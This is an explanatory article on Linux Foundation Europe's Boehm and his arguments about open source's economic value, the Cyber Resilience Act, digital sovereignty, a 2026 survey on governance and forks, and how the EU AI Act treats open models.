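Companies and governments in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, and the economy gained between €65 billion and €95 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Open source can boost EU economy and digital autonomy, study finds* (2021). OpenForum Europe's *Open Source Impact Study* gives the same range for open source's contribution to the EU's GDP.

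The researchers measured open-source activity by counting GitHub contributors and commits (recorded changes to a project's files) for each country and year. They used regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another, to relate this activity to GDP, productivity, exports, start-ups and other outcomes. For many outcomes, they used fixed effects, which remove permanent differences between countries, such as location. This prevents a country that is always rich and always active from distorting the result.

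They also made a separate cost-based estimate by working out how much labour the commits had required and what it would have cost. Case studies and a survey added evidence from companies and other organisations.

The regressions do not clearly separate cause from effect. If a country's software industry is booming, its GDP will rise and its programmers will probably make more commits, even if open source did not contribute to the boom. Fixed effects do not solve this problem, because a boom is not a permanent difference between countries.

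Counting commits by country is also an indirect way to measure economic benefit. A Polish company can use a program written in California without anyone in Poland making a commit. And a commit counts as one whether it corrects a spelling mistake or adds a major feature.

The two headline figures also don't show how much another euro of public money would bring in. Dividing one by the other gives a return of at least €65 for every euro invested, but programmers in 2018 were building on code and skills from earlier years, which the €1 billion does not appear to include.

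Other methods give very different results. Researchers at Harvard Business School, whom Willison (2024) quotes, valued widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side, roughly the cost of writing it again once, and $8.8 trillion on the demand side, the cost if every company that uses it had to write its own. They also estimated that 5% of developers create 96% of the demand-side value, which is another reason to be careful with a model that counts every commit equally.

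## What has Boehm argued about European regulation, digital sovereignty and AI?

Boehm had advised the European Commission on open source as a researcher. Since June 2023 he has dealt with EU policy as an employee of the Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts projects such as the Linux kernel and Kubernetes and gets much of its income from member companies. He works for its European branch, which started in 2022. In February 2026 Linux Foundation Europe (2026) reported nearly 200 members and seven projects. Thierry Carrez replaced Gabriele Columbro as its general manager in March 2026.

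As senior director for community development, Boehm tries to get everyone with an interest in European open source to work together, according to Linux Foundation Europe. He gives talks, co-writes survey reports and meets policymakers. In January 2026 he and three others represented the organisation at a European Parliament breakfast about a proposed EU Sovereign Tech Fund, which would pay to maintain important open-source software. The account of the event by Linux Foundation Europe (2026) does not record what he said.

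### A third sector

When he took the job, Boehm told Perlow that open source is a sector of its own alongside business and the state, with its own culture and governance norms. Manufacturers worry about the security and upkeep of the components they use. Regulators want to protect the public without stopping innovation, and developers want to get on with their work. Boehm thought all three ultimately wanted secure and stable software, so they could find common ground.

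He also said that downstream companies are responsible for how they use the software the community gives away, and that a company that builds it into a product has to make that product comply with the law. He thought European industry did not yet understand this. In his view, the community could not expect regulators to leave it alone forever, so it should talk to them and offer guidance. The Cyber Resilience Act was still a proposal at the time, and many open-source organisations feared that it would make volunteers liable for other people's products.

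Three years later, in the abstract of a June 2026 talk, Boehm (2026) put the argument more sharply, calling it wrong to analyse open source as a market. He described upstream work as a global commons in which people take part voluntarily, share the governance and let everyone use the results. It makes no products and sets no prices. If the governance fails, anyone can fork the project by copying the code and developing it separately. Boehm considers this faster, cheaper and more precise than regulatory intervention.

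OpenSearch, the subject of a talk at FOSS Backstage (2025), is a fork of the search software Elasticsearch and its companion Kibana. Amazon started it in 2021 after the company that develops Elasticsearch changed the licence. The fork succeeded, but it had the backing of one of the world's largest companies. A few volunteers would have had the same right to copy the code but much less chance of maintaining it.

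The line between upstream and downstream is also less clear than the abstract suggests. A company that writes a database, publishes the code and sells a supported version is both upstream and downstream. In its response to a Commission consultation, Boehm's employer, Linux Foundation Europe, describes open source as a mixture of several commercial and governance models.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

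The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security duties for products with digital elements, from phones to industrial software. The upstream–downstream distinction matters in law because the CRA places the heaviest duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on organisations that support open-source projects as "open-source software stewards".

| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who markets a product under their own name in the course of business | An organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use |
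| Main duties | Assess risks, check components from others, fix vulnerabilities throughout the support period, report attacks | Have a security policy, cooperate with authorities, report attacks to the extent that it is involved in development |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

People who contribute code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act. But a company that earns money from its own open-source program may well count as a manufacturer, whatever the licence.

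Suppose a company sells a thermostat that contains an open-source encryption library, and a foundation is the library's steward. Attackers use a flaw in the library to break into thermostats. The company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also repair its thermostats, tell the library's maintainers about the flaw and, if it has written a fix, share the fix with them. The foundation needs a policy for handling such reports, but it is not responsible for the thermostats. The company has to protect its customers even if the maintainers have no time to help. Boehm described a similar division of responsibility in 2023.

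Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including the steward's, start on 11 December 2027. Companies' preparations are uneven. In the Linux Foundation's 2026 survey, 63% of companies had raised their spending on tracing where their software components came from, according to Goodtech's *Souveraineté numérique* (2026). MSP Channel's *Shift toward digital autonomy in the EU* describes a different survey, in which only 16% of respondents had a plan for new rules such as the CRA.

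Boehm presented the Linux Foundation's compliance work at FOSS Backstage in 2025. His abstract describes an effort to reorganise relations between the foundation's upstream projects and downstream manufacturers around the Act's new roles, but does not detail the measures. In October 2026 he spoke on security again, with Madalin Neag, the EU policy adviser of the Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project. Boehm and Neag (2026) argued that Europe's resilience depends on using globally developed open source in a secure and standardised way.

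### Should open-source projects have stricter duties?

One argument for stricter duties is that a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands of products, and preventing it upstream is cheaper than repairing every product afterwards. Manufacturers may also be unable to see the problem. Between 2021 and 2024 an attacker won the trust of the maintainer of xz, a small compression tool, and put a backdoor into it. Companies that used xz had little chance of noticing, because the weakness was in how the project chose whom to trust. Daphne Preston-Kendal warned at FOSS Backstage (2026) that language models will make such attacks more common, including against well-maintained projects.

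Æva Black made a broader case in the same conference's opening keynote, arguing that regulation could help. The industry has relied on open source for 20 years without investing enough in its security and maintenance, which has increased risks worldwide. This argument supports rules for the companies that underinvested more than it supports putting duties on the volunteers they relied on. The maintainer of xz, for example, was an unpaid volunteer, and a legal duty would not have given him more time.

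Even the steward's light duties may put organisations off. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, feared that setting up and running a steward in Europe would be too difficult. The Eclipse and Apache foundations raised similar concerns. In *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package*, the Open Source Initiative welcomed the Commission's 2026 proposals to address some of these concerns. The Commission also promised to speed up voluntary security attestations, which are statements about a program's security that manufacturers could use in their own checks. It did not explicitly mention money for these attestations.

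Boehm's position suits his employer in one respect, since the Linux Foundation would rather be a steward than a manufacturer. It is less convenient for the foundation's members, because many of them sell products and have to bear the costs he assigns to them.

### Why using open source is not enough

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state or organisation to control and adapt the technology it depends on. European governments often hope to gain it by replacing foreign proprietary software with open source, but Boehm argued at FOSS Backstage in March 2026 that this is not enough. According to his abstract, sovereignty comes from technical capacity and influence in the community rather than from the freedoms in a licence. *Reflections from FOSS Backstage 2026* (2026), on Dawn Foster's Fast Wonder Blog, similarly summarises his argument, that countries have to take part in open source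 as well as adopt it.

For example, the licence of an open-source office suite allows a city to add a feature its staff need, such as better support for screen readers, but the city can only do so if it employs or hires someone who understands the code. If the city keeps the change to itself, it has to add it again to every new version. If it wants the change in the shared version, the project's maintainers have to accept it, and they are more likely to listen to someone who has worked with them for years. A city that only downloads the suite cannot influence the project's community, just as it could not control its previous supplier.

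Boehm's employer also concludes from this that Europe should seek more influence in global projects rather than build a separate "European Open Source". The European Commission's *The EU Open Source Strategy* focuses instead on promoting European open alternatives to proprietary products from outside the EU. The two approaches can overlap, since a European company can build an alternative from global components, but they compete for the same money and programmers.

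The main risk in relying on global projects is political. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Can open source secure Europe's digital infrastructure?* warns that Europe may depend on infrastructure run by outsiders whose decisions conflict with its security or economic interests. The Linux Foundation is American, and if the US government ordered it to exclude certain contributors, years of participation might count for little. The licence would then matter a great deal, because it would let Europeans take the code and continue developing it without the foundation. They would still need people who knew the code, which supports Boehm's point about capacity, but his abstract underrates the licence. His later writing is more careful and treats an open licence as necessary.

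### The 2026 survey

Boehm tried to quantify this argument in a post of 2 December, *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance* (Boehm, 2026). The post presents the Linux Foundation's fifth annual survey of open source in Europe, which drew on responses from 367 organisations and ten interviews with maintainers, policymakers and practitioners. *2026 State of Open Source Europe* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that sovereignty was a strategic priority for 94% of the organisations, but 31% had no formal governance of how they choose, use and contribute to open-source software.

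Boehm contrasts that 31% with Europe's share of commits to projects such as OpenStack and Kubernetes, which is almost 40%. But the two figures cover different groups, so a few large companies could write most of Europe's commits while many others have no policy.

The survey also compares what organisations get out of open source with what they spend on it.

| Activity | Benefit for each €1 of cost |
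|---|---|
| Open source, with advanced governance | €4.60 |
| Open source, with no formal governance | €3.60 |
| Contributing code upstream | €3.30 |
| Contributing to the community in other ways | €2.50 |

On these figures, an organisation that spends €100,000 gains €460,000 with advanced governance and €360,000 without any. But governance may not be the cause of the difference. Organisations with more skilled staff may write better policies and also make better use of the software. Those that have invested in governance may also be more inclined to believe that it pays.

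Boehm presents the first two figures as evidence that participation pays for itself, while the Linux Foundation describes them as the return on open source in general. If the Foundation's description is right, they include the benefit of simply using free software, and the two lower figures for contributions are better evidence for his argument.

The other half of his argument concerns private forks, which are modified copies of a project that organisations maintain for themselves. Whenever the original project publishes a new version, the organisation has to reapply its changes, resolve any conflicts and test the result. The BBC, for example, has maintained a fork of dash.js, a program for playing video in a browser. Its engineers told FOSS Backstage that contributing changes to the original project was one way to reduce this work.

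In the survey, 48% of organisations had private forks. The typical one spent 311 hours per release cycle on them, across about ten projects according to Goodtech. With four cycles a year, that would be roughly three quarters of a full-time job. Heavy users of forks averaged close to 3,000 hours per cycle. Boehm calls private forking "a trap" because the work returns with every release. The forks he praised in June were public ones that a new community can share.

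The hours measure the work private forks require, but not what organisations gain from them. A company may need a change the upstream project has rejected, or one it cannot publish for security reasons. The estimates are also rough, since 28% of respondents could not say how much work their forks required.

The publisher, the Linux Foundation, has an interest in the results because it depends on organisations taking part in open-source projects. Boehm wrote the survey report with his colleague Paula Grzegorzewska, who had also worked on the Commission's 2021 study. The sponsor was NeoNephos, one of the projects Linux Foundation Europe supports. The foundation has published the data, so other researchers can check the calculations, but they cannot correct for organisations that did not respond.

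### What has Boehm said about AI?

In 2023 Boehm spoke briefly about AI, telling Perlow he hoped open-source software would help people understand how "data models and infrastructure operate". He called this the area with the highest uncertainty.

By December 2026 he was more definite, writing that AI would change what open-source contributors focus on and that this would dramatically alter how communities govern themselves in the coming years. The survey offers little evidence either way. In it, 76% of organisations said AI tools helped them get more value from the open-source software they already had, which concerns users more than the communities that write it.

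One can infer from Boehm's research on governance norms how such a change might happen. If AI writes most of the code, programmers may lose the special respect they had in the communities he studied, and choosing which code to accept will matter more. One person could submit 50 changes in an afternoon, and the maintainers would still have to check them all. KDE's policy of giving developers wide access to its code would then work only if people found mistakes quickly enough.

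Communities also have to decide whether to accept AI-written code at all. Andreas Kotulla and Chan-jo Jun said at FOSS Backstage in 2026 that people who distribute it knowingly risk breaking the law. Boehm found that volunteer communities are slow to agree on rules that affect everyone in a project, as a rule on AI-written code does.

The EU's AI Act treats open source more leniently in some respects. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers set during training), its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

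The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open-source AI systems, meaning finished applications, are generally exempt too, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. A company that turns an open model into a tool for selecting job applicants must therefore meet all the obligations for a high-risk system.

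Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future criticised the compromise in December 2023 because it allowed open models to be less transparent and less well documented than proprietary ones. This casts doubt on Boehm's hope of 2023. Anyone can run and examine a model with public weights, which is more than most proprietary developers allow, but the weights alone do not show how the developers trained it or why it behaves as it does.

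Boehm mentions the AI Act in his June 2026 abstract as one of several EU measures that depend on distinguishing upstream work from downstream business. The Act follows that distinction only in part. In the job-application example, the downstream company bears the duties for the finished tool. But the developer of a very large open model also has extensive duties, even if it gives the model away and sells nothing.

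The abstract does not show whether Boehm thinks this is right. Neither the abstract nor the 2023 interview contains a view on whether developers should release the weights of powerful models or whether AI could cause a catastrophe.
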